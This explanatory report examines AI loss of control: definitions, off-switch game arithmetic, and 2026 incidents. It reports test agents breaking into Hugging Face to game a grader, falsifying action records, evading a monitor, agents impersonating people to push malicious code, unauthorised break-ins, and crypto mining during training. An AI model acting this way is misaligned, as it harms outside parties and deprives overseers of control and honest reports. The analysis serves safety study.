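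Waymo's driverless fleet can drive itself for millions of miles, but during the San Francisco blackout it still depended on people and a working grid. The cars needed remote staff to answer their requests and field crews to fetch the ones that couldn't drive on. Waymo's own buildings also lost power, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m., well before the queue of requests built up.

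Physical work also slows AI systems down, but less than it first seems, because a capable system can reach the same result with less of that work. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 experiments to find a new battery material, each with one day of planning and four days of lab work. The project takes 500 days. If software makes the planning instant, the project still takes 400 days. If the software also chooses experiments so well that 20 are enough, the project takes only 80 days.

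The limit is weaker still if a system can pay people to do the physical work, since the worker may not know who is paying or what the job is for. Someone who would refuse to help with an obviously harmful plan might do one small, ordinary part of it. There is little evidence for this so far, since the people on RentAHuman seem mostly to hire one another. Running a power station would also be much harder than paying someone to hold a sign, because it takes thousands of skilled people who talk to each other and would probably notice something wrong.

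Networked equipment is a stronger objection to the idea that needing human labour limits what an AI system can do. People have already built these machines, so a system wouldn't have to build its own if it gained access to them. Waymo can change the behaviour of thousands of cars with one update, and any person or program that controlled its update system could do the same. Cars, chargers and factory machines are often connected in this way because it makes them cheaper to maintain.

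Robots may eventually do more of the maintenance and manufacturing. Their use is growing quickly in some places. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and about 100 million more in the next six months. But factories grow far more slowly than software spreads. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, and a fleet of that size would take eight years to reach about a million if it doubled every year. People would still have to make the parts for those cars unless robots had taken over much of the mining and manufacturing.

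The need for human labour is therefore good evidence that no AI system could do without people today or in the next few years. It is weaker evidence that a system couldn't do serious damage, because damage takes much less labour than lasting independence. A program that disabled a power grid might also disable itself, but the people who depended on the grid would still lose their electricity. The need for human labour protects people best where essential equipment works without a network connection and someone nearby knows how to run it by hand.

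## What control over an AI system is and what counts as losing it

Someone who can run a power station by hand keeps control of the electricity supply even when the software fails. Most official definitions of losing control are narrower and concern whether people can direct and stop the AI system itself. Experts who seem to disagree about how near the danger is may partly mean different things by "losing control".

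### How the definitions differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". If criminals steal an AI system and use it to empty bank accounts, this is misuse rather than loss of control, because the criminals control the system even though its owner no longer does.

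Other definitions are much broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this happens whenever an agent ignores an instruction. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The bill would probably cover the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, as well as most of the violated instructions that worry the United Nations scientific panel. These cases fall far short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

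To find out what researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They placed each of these by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and proposed three degrees:

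- A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. They took this figure from a US government threshold for national emergencies.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none was a deviation, the paper argues that small failures shouldn't count as loss of control. Most deviations are better described as unsanctioned actions, meaning acts beyond a system's authority that people can still stop or repair.

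The threshold depends heavily on whose losses matter. If an AI system had caused Knight Capital's $460 million loss, it would count only as a deviation on this scale, though most people at Knight would probably have considered it more serious than that.

Another weakness of the scale is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario scores equally on both. This leaves no clear place for a harmless program that nobody can ever delete, or for a fault that kills thousands of people in a minute and then stops. The middle category is also very wide. It starts at $1.4 billion, while the top of the scale is $550 trillion, roughly 390,000 times as much.

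*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control and separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In this scheme, a permanent loss need not mean extinction, because people could survive in a world they no longer shape. A government can plan its response to the first kind of loss but can only try to prevent the second.

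### Control as setting and achieving goals

These definitions describe the loss of control without specifying what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so power over the fields is not enough to achieve the goal of eating. The goal must also depend on what somebody does. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, or an honest lottery, because nobody can reliably win it.

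People can have some control over a complex system even though complete control is impossible, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. They therefore have control to lose, although some sceptics say they never had any. It matters who is in control, and of which goals. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while the survivors lost the crossing they had paid for but achieved the more important goal of staying alive.

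On this account, control requires four conditions, each of which AI can undermine: goals that people can change, a working control loop, a wide enough range of responses, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal.

**Goals that people can change.** A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose the whole trip if they can't let go of the original plan. An AI system can fix a goal in place if it is too expensive for its owner to replace, or if it runs somewhere nobody can alter it. People can also set goals they can't reach because they overestimate what AI tools will do for them.

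**A working control loop.** This is the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that failed in the Cruise crash. AI can weaken any of these steps. For example, some pollsters have replaced interviews with AI simulations of voters, which reportedly made their results less accurate. A campaign that relies on such polls may spend its money in the wrong towns, even if everyone on the campaign makes sensible decisions.

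Carlucci and colleagues list four places to look for a failure in the loop, which can be applied to a person whose job is to stop an agent. The person may make the wrong choice despite having accurate information, or may choose wrongly because the information is late or false. The stop command may never arrive, or it may arrive but not have the expected effect, perhaps because another program restarts the agent. Pressing the stop button in a test shows whether the command gets through, but not whether anyone would know when to press it.

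In 1956, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated in his law of requisite variety that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose an agent can fail in 12 ways, its operators have three possible responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each kind of failure. Each result can then come from at most three kinds of failure, one for each response, so the 12 failures must lead to at least 12 / 3 = 4 different results. If only one result is acceptable, the operators need at least 12 responses.

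Speed and availability matter as well as the number of possible responses. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. In 2014, Switzerland's air force worked only office hours, so it had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside them, although its own jets were able to fly. Control depends on what a system will do in practice, which Chin and colleagues call its effective variety, rather than on what it could do, which they call its intrinsic variety.

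AI can upset the balance by reducing people's capacity to handle disturbances or by adding more disturbances. The payments company Klarna cut its workforce after AI assistants took over two-thirds of its customer service chats, then admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. In the meantime, it had fewer people to handle whatever the assistants couldn't. Courts face more disturbances even if they lose no staff, because fake evidence is now easy to make and hard to check.

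Control over an AI system depends partly on whether its subsystems' goals fit the overall goal. If a delivery company pays drivers for each barcode they scan at the right address, drivers may scan the barcodes without delivering the packages. AI systems can fail their owners in a similar way. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit applicants as high-risk, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Subsystems can also work against each other. Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million, which helped neither the sellers nor Amazon.

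Variety and alignment often conflict. Tighter limits keep an agent closer to its owner's goals but leave it fewer ways to deal with surprises. For example, an agent with read-only access to a bank account can't send money to the wrong person, but it also can't pay an urgent bill.

This account is better for diagnosing a failure than for deciding whether an emergency has begun. A farmer who loses a crop to drought has lost control in this sense. Chin and colleagues accept that AI has been causing some loss of control for a long time. A law requiring companies to report every such loss would produce far too many reports, so regulators need a narrower definition.

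### Losing a system and losing an outcome

People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of anything they care about. For example, an agent might ignore every command but remain confined to a sealed computer. People can also lose control of outcomes while every system obeys its user. Courts, for instance, could become unable to tell real evidence from fakes that AI systems produced at a user's request. Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of AI risk often assume that losing control of a system leads to losing control of outcomes, without explaining how.

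People can lose control because an AI system takes it or because they gradually give it up. Gruetzemacher calls a loss adversarial if the system works against people's attempts to control it. An accidental loss comes from the way people and systems are connected. For example, agents might interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or people might depend on a system too much to switch it off.

Accidental and adversarial losses of control need different responses. Circuit breakers, like those that pause share trading, suit accidental losses because the trouble ends when the connection is cut. An adversarial system may adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that can escalate from isolating particular machines to shutting down power supplies. Shutting down power would itself cause terrible harm, since hospitals and food supplies also depend on electricity.

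Developers can give up control of AI systems through decisions that look like good management, even if no system resists them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. Staff may then struggle to verify that oversight.

"Irreversible" is ambiguous too, because it can mean that a system can't be stopped or that the damage it did can't be repaired. A robotaxi that hits someone and then stops is back under control, but the injury remains. Stix and colleagues judge persistence only by whether the system can be stopped. They compare stopping it to interrupting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, too, a short accident can do permanent damage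 without being a loss of control.

Whether people can regain control also depends on how they prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that measures such as fitting energy equipment with physical shut-offs that only people can operate could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly. The same AI system might therefore cause a permanent loss of control in one country and a temporary loss in another that was better prepared.

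### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases show how much depends on the choice of definition.

| Case | Can people stop it? | Outside anyone's control, at extreme cost? | Degree of loss | What people can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's records for an hour | Yes | No | Deviation | Protect the records during that hour |
| An agent copies itself to unknown machines | Not until they find every copy | Probably, if the copies can run | Unclear while the copies do no harm | Decide whether the agent exists |
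| A hospital depends on a faulty system | Yes, but nobody dares | Arguable | Depends on the damage | Change how the hospital works |

In the first case, an engineer notices the deletions and cuts off the agent's access. The company recovers the records by the evening if it has backups, and otherwise loses them for good. The agent is equally under control either way, because backups affect only how much damage the deletions do.

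In the second case, the engineer stops the original agent within a minute, but that hardly helps. Suppose there are 200 copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. On average they will miss ten, and their chance of finding all 200 is 0.95 to the power 200, or about one in 29,000. A single missed copy could start the problem again if it can make more copies. Large models need expensive chips to run, which limits where an active copy could run undetected, but a dormant copy needs only storage space.

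The copies may have done no damage yet, so a definition based on economic cost would treat them as trivial. A definition based on the difficulty of regaining control would treat them as serious, and is more useful here because it lets people act before the copies do any harm.

In the third case, a system that schedules a hospital's operations and staff begins to make dangerous mistakes. The off switch works, but the staff no longer know how to run the hospital without the system. Suppose switching it off abruptly would cause three extra deaths, and leaving it on causes one a month. Waiting another month always looks better, because one death is fewer than three. After six months, six people have died and the hospital still can't run without the system.

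Managers could regain control by retraining staff and restoring manual procedures while the system is still running. That would be expensive, but probably not extremely expensive for one hospital, which could also send patients elsewhere. If every hospital in the country used the same system, there would be nowhere to send them, and the loss of control would come much closer to meeting the strictest definitions, even if nobody had seized control.

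### The off-switch game

An off switch is also useless if the agent prevents people from using it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues worked out when an agent would better achieve its own goal by letting a person control the switch. In their model, the agent aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

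Suppose the action is worth +40 to the person with probability 0.8, and −60 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to someone who always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is worth 32(1 − *e*) − 12*e* = 32 − 44*e*, which is more than 20 only if *e* is below 12/44, or about 0.27.

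A more confident agent has less reason to defer. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 35 and deferring is worth 38 − 41*e*. Deferring is now better only if the person is wrong less than about 7% of the time.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring, *e* = 0 | Deferring, *e* = 0.1 | Deferring, *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
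| 0.95 | 35 | 38 | 33.9 | 25.7 |

Deferring to a person helps when the person blocks a bad action and hurts when they block a good one. If an action has a 0.95 chance of being good, there is so little harm to prevent that even a fairly careful person does more harm than good. Acting without deferring therefore makes sense if the agent's confidence is justified. But suppose the agent estimates the chance at 0.95 when it is really 0.8, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 35 and deferring 33.9, so it acts. Acting is really worth 20 and deferring 27.6, so it should have deferred.

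Delay also makes deferring less valuable. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 5, deferring in the original example is worth only 27 − 44*e*, and it is the better choice only if the person is wrong less than about 16% of the time. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day would have little reason to ask about most of them.

The model's most important assumption is that the agent aims at what is good for the person. An agent with some other goal gains nothing from the person's judgement, so its uncertainty about human wishes gives it no reason to defer. The model also assumes that the person knows more than the agent about whether the action is good, and that the agent has a sensible estimate of how often the person makes mistakes.

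Critics have disputed each of these assumptions. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showed that if a programmer makes a mistake in describing what people might value, the agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true value isn't among the possibilities the agent considers, the agent can become confident in a wrong answer and treat the person's objection as an error. Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a related worry, that an agent no longer benefits from asking people once it has learned all it can from them.

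*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. An agent with private information may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. For example, it may know that an alarming change to a program is safe, while the person has no way to check. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth adds that an agent might not value learning what people prefer, or might doubt that deferring to them would reveal their real preferences.

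The arithmetic is still correct despite these objections, but it supports a much narrower conclusion. Uncertainty can give a well-designed agent a reason to accept being switched off, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will. Developers don't train today's language models to maximise a person's payoff under carefully measured uncertainty, so experiments on those models are better evidence than the arithmetic of how they respond to shutdown.

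The game also sets the value of switching off at 0, which is wrong for the hospital. If switching the system off there is worth −100, even a perfect overseer will allow an action worth −60, because the action does less harm. If the hospital practises working by hand until switching off is worth only −20, the same overseer will block that action.

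## What AI agents have done without permission

AI agents have broken into companies' computer systems and sent deceptive messages to strangers without being asked to do either. People have so far been able to end such episodes, so they count as unsanctioned actions rather than a loss of control. Most of the best-documented cases come from security tests in 2026, for which the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents normally have.

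### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

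The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI also intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do.

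ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

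About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Roughly 95% of these ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several of the company's other systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They also took over someone else's testing application and used it as a base for the attack.

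The attack appears to have done limited harm to Hugging Face's customers. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces findings that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild servers and replace many passwords and keys. It also had trouble investigating the attack, because the safety filters on the commercial AI models it first tried couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the analysis. Hugging Face instead ran a freely available Chinese model on its own computers.

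### How people stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and locked the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack had weakened. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs.

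OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Over the next six days, agents turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator control of one group of machines. A security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

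Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | The staff on call advised that the run could continue |
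| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal software service crash | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Staff were able to stop the agents at any time, but they didn't have an accurate picture of what the agents were doing. The same kind of failure occurred in the Cruise crash. In early July, responders closed a security hole without realising that the agents had been working together, so within days the agents found another way to communicate.

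OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and warns staff about dangerous plans, but didn't use it on this test. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

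Investigators have to infer an agent's motives from its actions, messages and written reasoning, and the written reasoning isn't always reliable. In this case, the three are mostly consistent.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. No agent could honestly pass that check on an impossible task, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader, such as replacing the target with an easier one or falsifying the record of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

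OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted its flag on 9 July and received full marks, so the agents gained nothing on the test by breaking into Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up answers, but the two accounts are compatible, since an agent searching for old test records could have been looking for either answers or information about the grader.

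A smaller group, 21 of the 100, cited helping other agents as a reason. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. OpenAI suspects that this habit carried over from training in which it rewarded agents for working together on the same task. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate where the habit came from.

The agents generally recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any.

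A few agents refused to take part. Others continued hacking but kept some limits. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked about it on the message board. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. None of the agents alerted anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

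About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. When the agents reasoned about avoiding detection, they mostly considered the grader and automatic security checks, and rarely mentioned deceiving people. This is some evidence that the agents were not plotting against OpenAI's staff, although a more successful deception would have been harder to find.

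The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to search them. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details from the report. The scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

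### Fake identities in a British test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had deceived members of the public. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open access to the internet so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

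In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then posed as several invented people to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some with harmful files attached.

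The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no harm from the actions, but says in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

The agents' permissions are less clear than in OpenAI's test. AISI had not explicitly forbidden them to deceive people online, because it thought models trained to behave well didn't need to be told. However, OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test instructions prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved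 the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The maintainer received the same messages whatever the agent believed, but a system that thinks he is a fictional character in a test may behave differently when it knows he is real.

### Anthropic's tests and Alibaba's training run

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The search covered 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), and all three cases involved the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular.

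These agents didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the internet connection open. An agent ordered to break into practice systems may then have been unable to tell them from real ones. Human error explains more of what happened here than in either of the other tests.

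Nobody stopped the agents at the time. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest cases dated from April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic suspended its security tests and told the organisations what had happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that it also temporarily halted some training.

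An earlier case arose in training, on tasks unrelated to breaking into computers. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work. Security alerts led them to discover that the agent had used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks called for. Alibaba lost computing time, and the researchers responded with tighter restrictions and more safety training. The case is puzzling because the currency would not have helped the agent with its programming tasks.

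### How common such behaviour is

The two tests with published totals give very different rates. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12.

Most of this gap probably comes from what each organisation examined. Anthropic counted only cases where a model had entered an outside organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of its test. AISI also gave every agent internet access and a difficult challenge. Its runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others to use, and later agents found them, which made similar behaviour more likely. The rate of nine in 43 for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor guide to what the model would do in another setting.

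OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI did not use these safeguards in the July test.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched about 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly and counted 698 incidents in which an AI system seemed to have deceived its user or acted against the user's wishes. That is about one incident per 260 transcripts, but this doesn't establish the rate in everyday use, because people mostly share conversations that surprise them.

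Suppose people post one ordinary session in 100,000 but one alarming session in 100. Alarming sessions would then be a thousand times as likely to appear in the collection, and the true rate would be about four in a million. Those posting rates are hypothetical, but the example shows how far the count could be from the real rate. The count could also be too low, because a company may not disclose that its agent deleted its records, and users can't post about deception they don't notice. The gym booking showed that these incidents happen outside laboratories. The count supports that too, but it is weaker evidence of how often they happen.

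### Whether human error explains these cases

People made serious mistakes in each of the security tests. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and left its monitoring off, AISI allowed unrestricted internet access, and Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker in the Hugging Face breach was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar methods, and that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating untrusted programs and protecting passwords.

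This is right about the remedies, because better isolation would have prevented much of the damage, whatever the agents were trying to do. But it doesn't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI's instructions named both the target and the method. A less capable or less persistent model would have failed the impossible tasks and stopped.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim discovered the attack and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI then delayed its own training runs. These events are hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, which the law firm Pinsent Masons notes some commentators have suspected. AISI, which sells no models, found its case independently.

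The evidence fits better with systems that treat a restriction as one more obstacle to a good score. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those that reasoned longest were mainly responsible for the incident. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of the system more often over time, and training then rewarded this behaviour. This is the same reward hacking seen in earlier coding tests, but by much more capable systems. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own case, in which deception emerged as a way to finish a hard task.

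All of this can be explained without malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack for Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent, but he was talking about OpenAI, not its agents. The absence of malice is only moderately reassuring, because an agent pursuing only a higher score can still do a great deal of damage in the process.

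It's also unclear who should answer for the damage. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that a student released as an experiment in 1988. The worm spread to thousands of computers, and the student was convicted under the same law. The comparison isn't exact, because the student released his program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained.

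### Whether people regained control

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and says current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the METR investigators warns in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot. Under the stricter definitions, none of these cases was a loss of control, because people could end the agents' activity without extreme sacrifice.

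| Case | Who ended it | How long it took | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI later stopped the test | Two days after the main attack began; 12 days after the agents' first messages | Stolen data, and servers to rebuild on both sides |
| AISI | AISI's security staff | About three days, but within an hour of the alert | Fake accounts and posts, which AISI and GitHub removed |
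| Anthropic | Nobody at the time; a later review found the cases | Up to three months before discovery | Break-ins that two of the organisations had not noticed |
| ROME | Alibaba's researchers, after security alerts | Unclear | Lost computing time |

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, these cases look like deviations, though the Hugging Face breach was not easy to contain. Containing it took two companies, outside security experts and the shutdown of a whole family of models. The broader definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would probably cover all four cases.

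The agents needed little from people, which is the strongest reason to see early signs of something worse. Hundreds of them divided up the work and kept going for days while their owner didn't know what they were doing. They also took over some of the systems that OpenAI would use to watch or limit them. A group of agents with a more dangerous aim could have used the same abilities.

But the agents also had weaknesses. They often got in one another's way, and some crashed their own runs during experiments. They tried hard to fool the grader, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents ever discovered a general way to do it. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. Hugging Face couldn't do that and had to shut them out of its systems one password and one server at a time.

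OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent's work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In July, the agents took several hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to the rest, so a pause within half an hour would have been fast enough. But the rule depends on someone taking the alert seriously, and on 27 June the staff who received one decided to continue the test.

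## Why many different goals may lead to seeking power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected passwords and took over servers because they expected this to help them pass a test. Getting passwords was an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Some researchers think very different final goals would give a capable agent reasons to seek the same few things, including its own survival, more resources and more power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. If they are right, an AI system could come into conflict with people without having a malicious goal, or even a strange one.

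### Useful, noticed and acted on

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but most file one because the trouble they would otherwise face would get in the way of their other goals. His version, the instrumental convergence thesis, can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

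1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives, keeps that goal and has more resources.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this.
3. An agent that notices this will usually act on it.
4. Therefore, many intelligent agents are likely to seek survival, unchanged goals and resources, whatever their final goals are.

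Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

The first premise is hard to deny, because an agent can't book a flight to Vienna after somebody has switched it off. An agent whose only goal is to be switched off would be an exception, but the premise only has to hold for a wide range of goals. The second premise also seems true, since current language models can explain why a task would go unfinished if their computer shut down.

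Most of the disagreement is about whether the agent would act to gain power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

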